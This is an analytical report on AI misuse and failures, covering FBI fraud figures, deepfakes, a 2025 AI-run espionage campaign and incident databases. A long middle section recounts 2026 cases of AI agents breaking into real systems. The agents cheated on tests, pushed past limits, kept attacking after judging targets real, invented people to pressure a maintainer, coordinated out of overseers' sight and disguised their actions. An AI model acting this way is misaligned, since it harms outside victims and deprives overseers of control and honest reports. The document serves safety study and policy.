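The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes complaints from victims of online crime in the United States. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints related to AI, with losses of $893 million, or 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. The FBI had not published such figures before, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), so they can't be used to tell whether this kind of crime is growing.

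| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses from that crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
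| Ransomware | 16 | $0 | 0% |

Investment fraud accounted for about 71% of the AI-related losses. Criminals use AI to hold thousands of different conversations at once, or to make videos in which a celebrity seems to recommend a scheme. The average loss per AI-related investment complaint was about $145,000. People aged 60 or over made 14% of all AI-related complaints but suffered 39% of the losses.

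The 16 attacks with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until someone pays, may have caused harm even though the recorded loss is zero. The FBI's ransomware figures normally leave out lost business, wages and repairs, and some victims report no loss.

The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" if the information in it refers to artificial intelligence. Nobody has to establish that the criminal used AI, so the count can be too low or too high. For example, if a widow sends money to a man without suspecting that a chatbot wrote all his messages, her loss isn't in the total. The total may include the savings another victim lost in a fake fund that advertised an "AI trading robot", even if the fraudster wrote every message himself.

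The FBI says that investment fraud of all kinds cost more than $8 billion, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That is probably true, but the comparison doesn't show it, because criminals may have committed much of the remaining fraud without AI.

Suppose that $T$ is the true loss from AI-enabled fraud, $r$ is the share of it that victims report, and $k$ is the share of those reported losses for which the victim mentions AI. If $F$ is the loss in complaints that mention AI although the criminal didn't use it, the recorded loss is

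$$L = rkT + F.$$

The Consumer Federation of America estimated the true cost of AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both this estimate and the group's estimate for all online crime are about seven times the FBI's figures. The group therefore seems to have applied one multiplier to everything, which may correct for $r$ but not for $k$ or $F$.

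The other two could matter a lot. If victims report a seventh of their losses, mention AI for half of those and never mention it wrongly, the true loss is $893 million × 7 × 2, or about $12.5 billion. If they still report a seventh and always mention AI when a criminal used it, but half the recorded sum comes from mistaken mentions, the true loss is only about $3.1 billion. Even an exact figure for $T$ wouldn't show how much of the loss AI caused, since people sold fake investments long before chatbots existed.

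### Cloned voices and fake intimate images

Fraud with a copied voice or face is well documented. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes company executives who authorised transfers of millions to impostors. Other victims sent smaller sums to someone posing as a loved one. The FBI recorded more than $5 million in losses in 2025 from such "distress" scams, in which a relative seems to be in an emergency. In December 2025 it warned of criminals who use altered pictures or recordings as false proof that they have kidnapped someone.

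Even careful listeners may be fooled by a cloned voice. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, people mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. A parent who believes their child is in danger probably listens less critically than a study volunteer.

According to the FBI, AI-linked employment fraud cost victims almost $13 million. The bureau has seen impostors in remote job interviews whose lips don't match the voice. They generally appear to want access to the employer's computer network, so the dollar figure may leave out most of the damage.

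Financial loss is an even poorer measure of harm from sexual images. The FBI's AI-related total includes 214 complaints of crimes against children, with recorded losses of $9,866, so ranking misuse by financial loss would put these crimes near the bottom.

Surveys give a better idea of the scale. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2%, or about 350 people, said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. The true share could be higher, because some victims don't know that such images exist and others may not want to tell a researcher. A few respondents may also have been wrong about how the images were made.

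Women and girls are the main targets of fake sexual images. Most "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, explicitly target women, and schools have reported pupils using them on classmates. Detection software can help a bank check a suspicious call, but it does much less for these victims, because a girl whose classmates share a fake nude of her suffers even if they all know it is fake. Preventing the harm means stopping people from making or sharing the image. Developers can remove sexual material from the training data for image models, which makes such pictures harder to generate, but users can often find another tool without safeguards.

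### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that people had used its model, Claude, to break into computer networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the campaign as the first documented large-scale cyberattack that ran without substantial human intervention.

Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them. It concluded with high confidence that the attackers were a group sponsored by the Chinese state. China's foreign ministry said the country does not support hacking. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions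 but didn't name the victims or estimate the damage.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the attackers got around that training. The case is clearly malicious misuse, but a safeguard also failed.

Based on the speed, number and pattern of the requests, Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People did the rest and made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. In one stage the company describes, the model worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step.

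This percentage measures labour rather than control over the campaign. People chose the targets, built the system that directed the model and decided which data to take. These decisions took little time, but the campaign depended on them.

Claude also made mistakes during the campaign. It often overstated its findings, and sometimes claimed to have login details that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which slowed them down. The tendency to invent facts, which can endanger a patient, gave the targets some protection here, though more reliable models would remove that protection.

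Anthropic first announced that the model had made thousands of requests per second, and a day later corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

Several security specialists doubted Anthropic's conclusions. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called the announcement "a marketing stunt". Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, didn't believe that the attackers could get models to do what nobody else could. Kevin Beaumont, another security researcher, objected that the company had published none of the digital traces that intruders leave behind. Other organisations could have used those traces to check their own networks, and outsiders could have used them to test the company's account. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, Beaumont also said that hackers could use existing methods to do what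 the report described.

Others took the campaign more seriously. Uren (2025), in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, argues that AI gives a real gain in speed and scale to attackers who would rather hack everything than stay hidden. He expects Western governments to keep using slower, quieter methods. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, reports that some respected experts urged organisations to invest in their defences before more such attacks arrived.

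The critics' strongest objection is that nobody outside Anthropic can check the 80% to 90% figure. Their objections give less reason to doubt that the misuse happened. Earlier that year, according to CyberScoop, researchers at New York University had already automated large parts of a ransomware attack with a public version of ChatGPT. Anthropic's incentives are mixed because it sells AI for defence and used the case to recommend it, but also had to admit that the attackers avoided detection long enough to launch their campaign.

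A company can report only the misuse it sees. Anthropic sees how a group uses Claude but not what that group does with other models, and no developer sees what an attacker does with an open-weight model on his own computer. Anthropic published another misuse report in September 2026. A public catalogue of security research lists 37 of the company's codes for hostile groups for that report, compared with one for the November 2025 report. The increase could come from more misuse, better detection or a decision to publish more.

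### Harm that has occurred and harm that experts fear

The International AI Safety Report 2026, for which Dietterich was a senior adviser, covers research published before December 2025. In it, Bengio and colleagues treat using AI for fraud, blackmail and fake intimate imagery as a harm that is already happening, although they lack good data on how often. For other kinds of misuse, they have good evidence that people are attempting them, but not that AI has made the damage worse.

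Criminals and groups linked to governments now use AI in cyberattacks, but Bengio and colleagues don't know whether it has made attacks more frequent or more severe overall. For example, attacks that exploit people's login details and identities rose by 32% in the first half of 2025, but part of that rise may reflect better detection. Bengio and colleagues think AI very likely contributed to the growth in phishing and deepfakes, because criminals are known to use it for both. They think it has played a limited role in data theft so far.

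They also had no report of an AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish without human help. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests on a simulated network, models improved quickly in the months after that evidence was collected, so the finding is a poor guide to late 2026.

Political manipulation is another case where attempts outnumber known successes. In one experiment, people's beliefs about trivia answers shifted by 17 percentage points after they talked to an AI system, compared with 9 after they talked to a person. Yet AI companies that investigated real influence campaigns found little sign that people widely shared the material. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated. Some AI-written posts surely went unrecognised, since people in another study mistook a model's text for a human's 77% of the time. But a chatbot doesn't remove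 the cost of getting a message in front of voters, which is often higher than the cost of writing it.

The use of AI to make biological and chemical weapons is mainly a feared harm. The evidence concerns the information models can provide. One recent model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon. They did so as a precaution, not in response to a discovered attempt. Making a weapon still requires equipment, regulated materials and practical skill, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that lack of skill was a serious obstacle for novices using the models of mid-2025.

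Evidence on whether AI helps people make weapons may remain limited even if the danger grows, because researchers who test this could break national security laws or international treaties, and governments keep much of the relevant information secret. Complaint figures give some information about fraud, which happens thousands of times a year, but they are almost useless for assessing the risk of a crime that might happen once and kill thousands of people.

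Bengio and colleagues also discuss "tampering", in which someone interferes with a model's development so that the model serves a hidden objective. This would be the kind of attack on an AI system that Dietterich and Horvitz had in mind. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has established that an outsider could do this to a real product. Experts disagree about whether ordinary security measures would prevent it.

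### Fires, traffic cones and hijacked robots

Fraud, fake images and espionage all involve general-purpose software. The machines Dietterich discussed in 2015 can also be targets, and harming them may take no technical skill. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown set fire to an empty Waymo robotaxi. In March 2025, the FBI issued a public notice about arson, gunfire and vandalism against Tesla vehicles and dealerships across the country.

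The attacks on Teslas are weak evidence about the risks of AI. Many of the attackers seem to have been angry about Elon Musk's role in the US government and would probably have burned Teslas that had no software. An arsonist also doesn't make the AI malfunction or use it as a tool, so fires fall outside the definitions of both an attack on an AI system and malicious misuse. Such attacks still matter to passengers, because a human driver can try to get away from a hostile crowd, while a driverless car that stops for anyone in its path may leave its passenger surrounded.

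In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco exploited this caution by putting traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise robotaxis, which made the cars stop where they were. This was an attack on an AI system, even if some of those involved thought of it as a prank, and it worked because stopping was the cars' safe fallback. A stranded car usually just annoys the drivers behind it, but it could delay an ambulance. Each cone stops only one car, so its reach is even smaller than that of an altered road sign.

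In 2024, intruders remotely took control of Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American homes and shouted racist abuse through the speakers. A vacuum cleaner is too weak to do much physical harm, but the same kind of access to a surgical robot or a car could kill someone. However, makers of such machines have more reason to protect them.

On 1 January 2025, a US soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas, injuring seven people. Police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the explosion. The case resembles the example of a self-driving car loaded with explosives, but he drove the truck there himself, so the AI he misused was the chatbot. It isn't clear that he needed the chatbot, since he could have looked for the same information elsewhere.

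An attacker may disable a hospital's AI system without targeting it. The FBI reported that healthcare was among the sectors hit hardest in 2025 by the ten most reported kinds of ransomware. A hospital that loses its computers can also lose the software that reads its scans, but the FBI's figures don't show how often that happened or whether it hurt any patients.

The FBI's list of crimes has no category for taking over a car, a robot or a medical device. A complaint about such an attack might appear under extortion if the attacker wanted a ransom, or under "other" if the attacker did it for fun, so nobody could use these figures to estimate $p$, the yearly chance of an attack on a fleet. Regulators could improve the evidence by requiring robotaxi companies to report deliberate interference separately from faults, along with the miles driven. Engineers would then have a rate for small attacks,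 though they would still have to guess the chance of a large one.

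## AI agents that broke into outside systems when no one intended it

In the 2025 espionage campaign, people chose the targets and an AI model did most of the work. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into computer systems no one had told them to attack. To the victims, these break-ins were much like crimes. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, reported its intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

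These intrusions count as algorithmic failures because no person meant harm. But the agents searched for weaknesses and used them, as a human attacker would, so the intrusions don't look much like a car missing a traffic cone. In two of the three cases, people had asked the agents to attack something, though not the systems the agents ended up in.

### Three intrusions

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The agents were meant to stay cut off from the internet, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they reached it and, over several days, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They obtained limited private data and login details for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had carried it out.

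OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat. When they couldn't solve a task, they looked for the answer on other companies' computers. Most already had the answer they needed, but they had read a public description of the test that mentioned a second check, and they kept going to satisfy it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the intrusion couldn't have improved their scores. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

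Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reports six runs in which Anthropic's models broke into the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, a model published harmful code that ran on 15 outside systems, including one belonging to a security company. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that ran the test environment.

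The Medicare breach happened before the attack on Hugging Face but became public only in September. In mid-June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in Australia. After it was refused some of the data, it got into an old government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. It copied non-public statistics and internal files, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). The statistics were totals that identified nobody, and the government believes the agent opened no personal records. OpenAI noticed the breach on 11 August while reviewing the activity of models in training. It told the government a month later, in an email to a general address that staff checked once a day. The company says the breach was unintentional, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create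 regulator after OpenAI breach*.

### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the closest thing to a failure rate for this behaviour, after its own tests went wrong in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve a challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer who had to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

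| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15% if the runs were independent. The true uncertainty is wider because one agent left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents found and reused what it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions also came from a single agent's sustained effort.

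The test conditions also made such actions more likely. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most the models could do. The task was a cyberattack on a simulated target. It was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible to solve within the rules. AISI hadn't told the agents not to deceive people, and it had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran.

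The 8.2% rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because someone who asks an agent to book a hotel, for example, normally uses a model with its filters on and doesn't ask it to break into anything. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, roughly 1,900 times lower than AISI's rate. The two figures measure different things, since AISI counted failed attempts and Anthropic counted break-ins, but the gap is still a good reason not to apply either number to another setting.

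The little evidence from ordinary use is reassuring, but it covers only one developer's models and one country's sites. Infobae reported that Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases involving Australian sites.

### A mistake in the set-up

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models' aims, though it admits the line isn't sharp. It had instructed the models to attack and told them that nothing they could reach was real. One model took the 2026 date on the computers as proof that the environment was staged. A human tester with the same instructions might have attacked the same systems, at least at first.

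OpenAI's mistakes also support this reading. One of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such missed signs. Like Uber in Tempe, OpenAI also had a safeguard it wasn't using. It had software that could monitor agents' reasoning but wasn't running it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. When OpenAI later tested a model with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

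On this view, engineers should apply hazard analysis to the test environment as well as to the finished product. They should check every connection before a run, watch the agents while they work and decide in advance who can stop them. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after one of its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The open connection explains how Anthropic's agents could reach their victims, but not everything they did afterwards. In four runs, an older model, Opus 4.7, eventually identified the target as real in its written reasoning but continued the attack. A newer model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic rightly warns against seeing a trend in three incidents, but this difference suggests that the model matters as well as the set-up. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting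 harder* (2026) also say that better security controls alone won't be enough. An agent that does research for a customer needs the internet, so its maker can't simply disconnect it.

### A task carried out too literally

In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior". It resembles the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem of 2015, in which a machine carries out a careless instruction literally.

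The agents were usually still working on what people had asked for, which supports this reading. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and AISI attributes its agents' actions mainly to persistence with the task. In OpenAI's test, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack. In Russell and colleagues' formula, the requirement $\psi$ was incomplete because it included finding the answer but omitted staying out of other people's computers.

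The Medicare breach is the best example of an AI agent breaking into an outside system when no one intended it. Nobody had asked the agent to attack anything, so it could not have mistaken a real target for a simulated one.

Clearer instructions would be the first remedy. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in bounds. But nobody can list every forbidden shortcut, so training has to change too. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common as it trained one of the models involved, and that the training then reinforced them. It is now expanding the use of graders that judge how a model completed a task as well as whether it did, and that reward a model for stopping safely when a task is impossible.

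The agents whose reasoning included an objection are harder to explain than a car that drives to the airport at 125 miles an hour, which may have no information that its passenger would object. One OpenAI agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. It continued after another agent posted a go-ahead that it had no authority to give. Other agents refused to take part.

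A model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of why it acts. According to AISI's technical report, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. Still, a misunderstood instruction is a weak explanation for what the agent did in a run where it had already written down the correct limit.

### An accident that works like an attack

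Willison (2026) classifies these cases as "accidental cyberattacks". AISI describes a shift in where harm can come from: agents with special access can exceed their authority even when nobody is misusing them. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face case calls it a major warning shot.

A separate name for these incidents could be useful because the usual defences against failure and misuse each miss part of the problem. Defences against ordinary errors aren't built for an error that looks for gaps in the safeguards, and defences against misuse, such as screening customers and blocking suspicious requests, are designed to stop people with bad intentions. An agent can go wrong in any run, then search for weaknesses and hide its actions as an attacker would. After someone publicly questioned the harmful code in AISI's tests, the agent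 edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

In the break-even calculation, the yearly chance of an attack, $p$, depended on what wrongdoers decided to do. With agents it can also grow with use. If each of $n$ runs has an independent chance $q$ of an intrusion, the chance of at least one is

$$p = 1-(1-q)^n.$$

If $q$ were one in a million (an invented figure) and a company did five million runs a year, $p$ would be more than 99%. The company could expect an intrusion almost every year, even if none of its customers were malicious. If agents can share what they find, their runs are no longer independent, and one agent's discovery can make the next intrusion easier. In the Hugging Face case, about 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unsanctioned message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

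Preventing these break-ins is mostly security work. Developers have to build containment that holds even if an agent tries to get out, and test it with simulated attacks, as OpenAI says it now does. They also have to stop agents from communicating without permission. Potential victims can use the same defences against agents as against criminals. In September, Australia told its departments to review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

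The main danger of a new name is that it may shift blame from the company to the agent. The Australian government's press release refers to "a rogue AI agent", but OpenAI chose the training, the task and the safeguards. Incident records also lack settled labels. A monitor on the OECD's website, which doesn't represent the organisation's official views, has two entries on Anthropic's breaches. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes them to a malfunction caused by misconfiguration, while OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) emphasises the unauthorised access.

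The three cases need different explanations. Anthropic's incidents look most like a mistake in the set-up, and the Medicare breach looks most like an agent pursuing its task past limits that no one had stated. The attack on Hugging Face had both problems, but it also involved coordination among agents, which neither problem explains well. A term such as "accidental cyberattack" is useful for that case if it means a kind of algorithmic failure, for which the builder remains responsible, and if it reminds engineers to defend against such a failure as they would against an intruder.

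### Liability without intent

Australia's government has begun to address intent in law. The agent that copied the Medicare files broke no current law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. No court has tested that claim, because no one formally reported a crime and so the federal police did not investigate.

On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) explains that one is to consider requiring companies to report "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents" within a fixed time. Another proposal is to look at options for a "failure to prevent" offence, which would presumably depend on a company's precautions and not on whether anyone meant harm. Tony Burke, the home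 affairs minister, argued that nobody should be able to plead that they didn't know the computer was loaded. Albanese also plans a regulator that can evaluate models and impose penalties, with legislation to follow in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents.

The government published the recommendations but not the review's findings, so outsiders can't tell what it concluded about the cause. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to have much deeper access, including complete transcripts, staff interviews and the ability to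 run the models themselves. It also suggests experiments in which developers remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. If an agent then stopped breaking into outside systems, with the same instructions and network access, that would be strong evidence that the training was at fault.

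## What incident counts and expert surveys say

Australia is considering requiring companies to report break-ins by their AI agents. Few places have such a requirement, and the public may learn little from it where it exists. Under the EU's AI Act, companies must report serious incidents to the authorities, but nobody has to publish the reports (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*). Anyone comparing counts of failures and misuse therefore has to rely on lists compiled mostly from the news.

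### From a news story to a database entry

The best-known list of AI incidents is the AI Incident Database. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, modelled it on aviation's accident records because AI companies were repeating one another's mistakes. An entry requires only an alleged harm or near miss involving an AI system and, unlike a report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, is not a finding about the cause.

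Anyone can submit a report to the database. Editors review the reports and group those about the same event into one incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) says the sources are mainly news and trade media. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, or 84%. Most of the contributors who described their methods submitted articles they happened to come across, though some used keyword alerts or searched for incidents. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on which articles these contributors find.

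The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, according to Atherton (2026) in *AI Incident Roundup*. People can't classify incidents in detail at that pace. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the database had more than 750 incidents by 2024, but only 214 had labels from a detailed harm classification developed at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

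The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify incidents, as *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes. The model first summarises the reports on an incident and lists the harms. It then assigns the incident to one of seven types of risk and classifies it by whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether the cause was intentional, and whether it happened before or after the system's release. In a separate step, the model rates the severity of each harm using only the list of harms, because commentary in news articles had caused errors in some ratings.

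The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes how the tracker's team tested this kind of classification on ten incidents. Two experts classified the incidents separately, then agreed on joint answers. On the questions about cause, which include intent, all eight language models matched the joint answers more often than the experts had matched each other. This is encouraging, but ten incidents is a very small sample, and one of the questions is easy because almost every incident happens after release.

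### About half of the incidents are intentional

The current tracker labels about half of all incidents as intentional, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's website. In an earlier edition, described in the repository's *Risk Classification Overview*, malicious actors accounted for 35% of all incidents and 57% of those from 2025, while system failures accounted for 22% overall. Of the 426 incidents with malicious actors, 329 (77%) were in the category for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which also includes blackmail, humiliating sexual images and cheating at school.

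According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share of intentional incidents rose every year. The table compares an earlier set of 988 incidents, from the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, with the tracker's data of 10 June 2026. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses the 10 June data.

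| Type of risk | Earlier set | June 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 283 | 567 | 284 |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 261 | 314 | 53 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 | 243 | 24 |
| Misinformation | 109 | 196 | 87 |
| Privacy and security | 76 | 112 | 36 |
| Other | 40 | 66 | 26 |
| All | 988 | 1,498 | 510 |

If the tool classified the older incidents the same way both times, malicious actors made up 56% of the additions and system failures 10%. The number of failures still rose by a fifth, but their share fell from 26% to 21% because the number of other entries grew faster.

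*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) found some malicious intent in 8 of the 92 incidents then in the database (9%), and concluded that most AI incidents were probably accidents. By June 2026 the share was 38%, a difference too large for classification errors alone to explain. Tools that generate convincing voices and videos became cheap in those years, and systems that make video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents. The 2021 count is therefore a poor guide to the current balance of accidents and misuse, which may also change.

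### Intentional does not mean malicious

Comparing 35% with 22% overstates the gap between misuse and failure because many failures are counted in other categories. A hiring program that rejects women because of its training data would go under discrimination, and a chatbot that invents a drug dose might go under misinformation, though neither requires anyone to intend harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which covers incidents pooled from three databases, uses a wider category of system failure that includes false information and security weaknesses as well as unreliable systems. On that definition, failures make up 796 of the 1,901 incidents that the researchers could link to the right company filings, or 42%. That figure covers only companies listed in the United States, not AI as a whole, and it includes some attacks.

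The tracker's label for intent also doesn't fit the distinction between failure and misuse well. A risk counts as intentional if the harm was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. A shop that uses facial recognition to follow its customers might qualify, even though it doesn't think it is doing harm. In the earlier edition, 51% of incidents were intentional but only 35% involved malicious actors, so at least 16% of all incidents were intentional but not in the malicious category.

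AI agents make it even harder to label incidents as intentional or unintentional. A classifier could reasonably call the Hugging Face break-in intentional because the agents were pursuing a goal, even though it was an algorithmic failure.

### Crash reports and fraud complaints

Carmakers have to report many crashes to NHTSA, so its records show how much a list based on news, such as the AI Incident Database, can miss. The database's self-driving entries are harder to total, but an older sample allows a rough estimate. CSET annotators classified 100 incidents by hand and tagged nine with autonomous driving, according to the database's *CSETv0* page. If that share still held, about 135 of the 1,498 incidents in the database as of June 2026 would involve autonomous driving. The true number may well be lower, because so many of the incidents added since then are deepfakes.

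In June 2022, NHTSA's first summary of its crash reports listed 392 crashes of cars with driver-assistance systems and 130 of cars with automated driving systems. That makes 522 crashes in less than a year, almost four times the estimate for the database's whole history. Waymo's robotaxis alone had been in about 180 crashes with injuries by the end of June 2026. Many of these crashes weren't the software's fault, and minor collisions seldom make the news, so it is reasonable to leave most of them out of the database. Still, using its entries to estimate how often self-driving cars crash would give a figure that is far too low.

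The database also misses cases of misuse, probably more often than it misses failures. The FBI received 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025 alone, about 40 times the number of incidents with malicious actors that the database had recorded for all years and countries. Part of the gap comes from how cases are counted, since a thousand victims of one fake investment fund could file a thousand complaints about a single incident, and some complaints may mention AI by mistake. But journalists rarely write about a pensioner who loses $5,000 to a voice-cloning scam, whereas a robotaxi that kills someone would be in the news within hours. If the database included every event, fraud would probably make up a larger share of the total.

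Allmendinger and colleagues searched the filings of listed companies for the 1,901 incidents and found that the companies had reported only 33 (1.7%). Daniel Atherton, the database's editor, told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and that not all of those reach the database.

Even a complete list would be hard to interpret, because it would give every incident the same weight. A fake video that embarrassed a politician for a day would count as much as the death of a pedestrian. The Michigan system that wrongly flagged more than 20,000 people for benefit fraud could be a single entry, as could one bad answer from a chatbot.

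### Why a rising count can hide a falling rate

The number of entries in a database depends on three things, which can be written as

$$C = E \times h \times r,$$

where $E$ is exposure, $h$ is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure and $r$ is the share of those events that reach the database. Engineers mostly want to know $h$, but the count alone doesn't reveal it.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these influences for one kind of failure. They looked at conversations in which Americans told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Using survey data, web traffic and figures published by OpenAI, they estimated that such conversations grew from 4 million to 12 million and harmful ones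 from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to about 33%.

On these estimates, exposure tripled and the harm rate fell to 0.56 times its earlier level. The share of bad conversations that reached the database must have grown 3.6 times, because

$$3 \times 0.56 \times 3.6 \approx 6.$$

Each conversation was probably becoming safer, although a reader who saw only the entries would have thought that chatbots were becoming much more dangerous. Total harm did grow, by about two-thirds. These conclusions are uncertain because Mengesha and colleagues had to assume that other companies' chatbots behaved like OpenAI's. Their model gave only a 59% probability that use had grown while the harm rate fell. Also, several of the 12 entries were tests or general warnings rather than descriptions of a particular person's conversation.

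The same method works badly for misuse. A company can count conversations or miles, but attackers don't report how often they try, and failed attacks usually go unrecorded. Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams but couldn't tell whether either was becoming more or less harmful per unit of exposure. For fraud with cloned voices, they had only a weak measure of exposure that didn't capture how many people criminals had targeted.

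The tracker's figures therefore show that journalists and volunteers recorded more deliberate harm as image and voice generators spread, not that a given AI system is more likely to be misused than to fail. This is useful to a newspaper editor or a bank, but much less relevant to a maker of surgical robots, because its products can't produce deepfakes.

### Severe physical harm by intent

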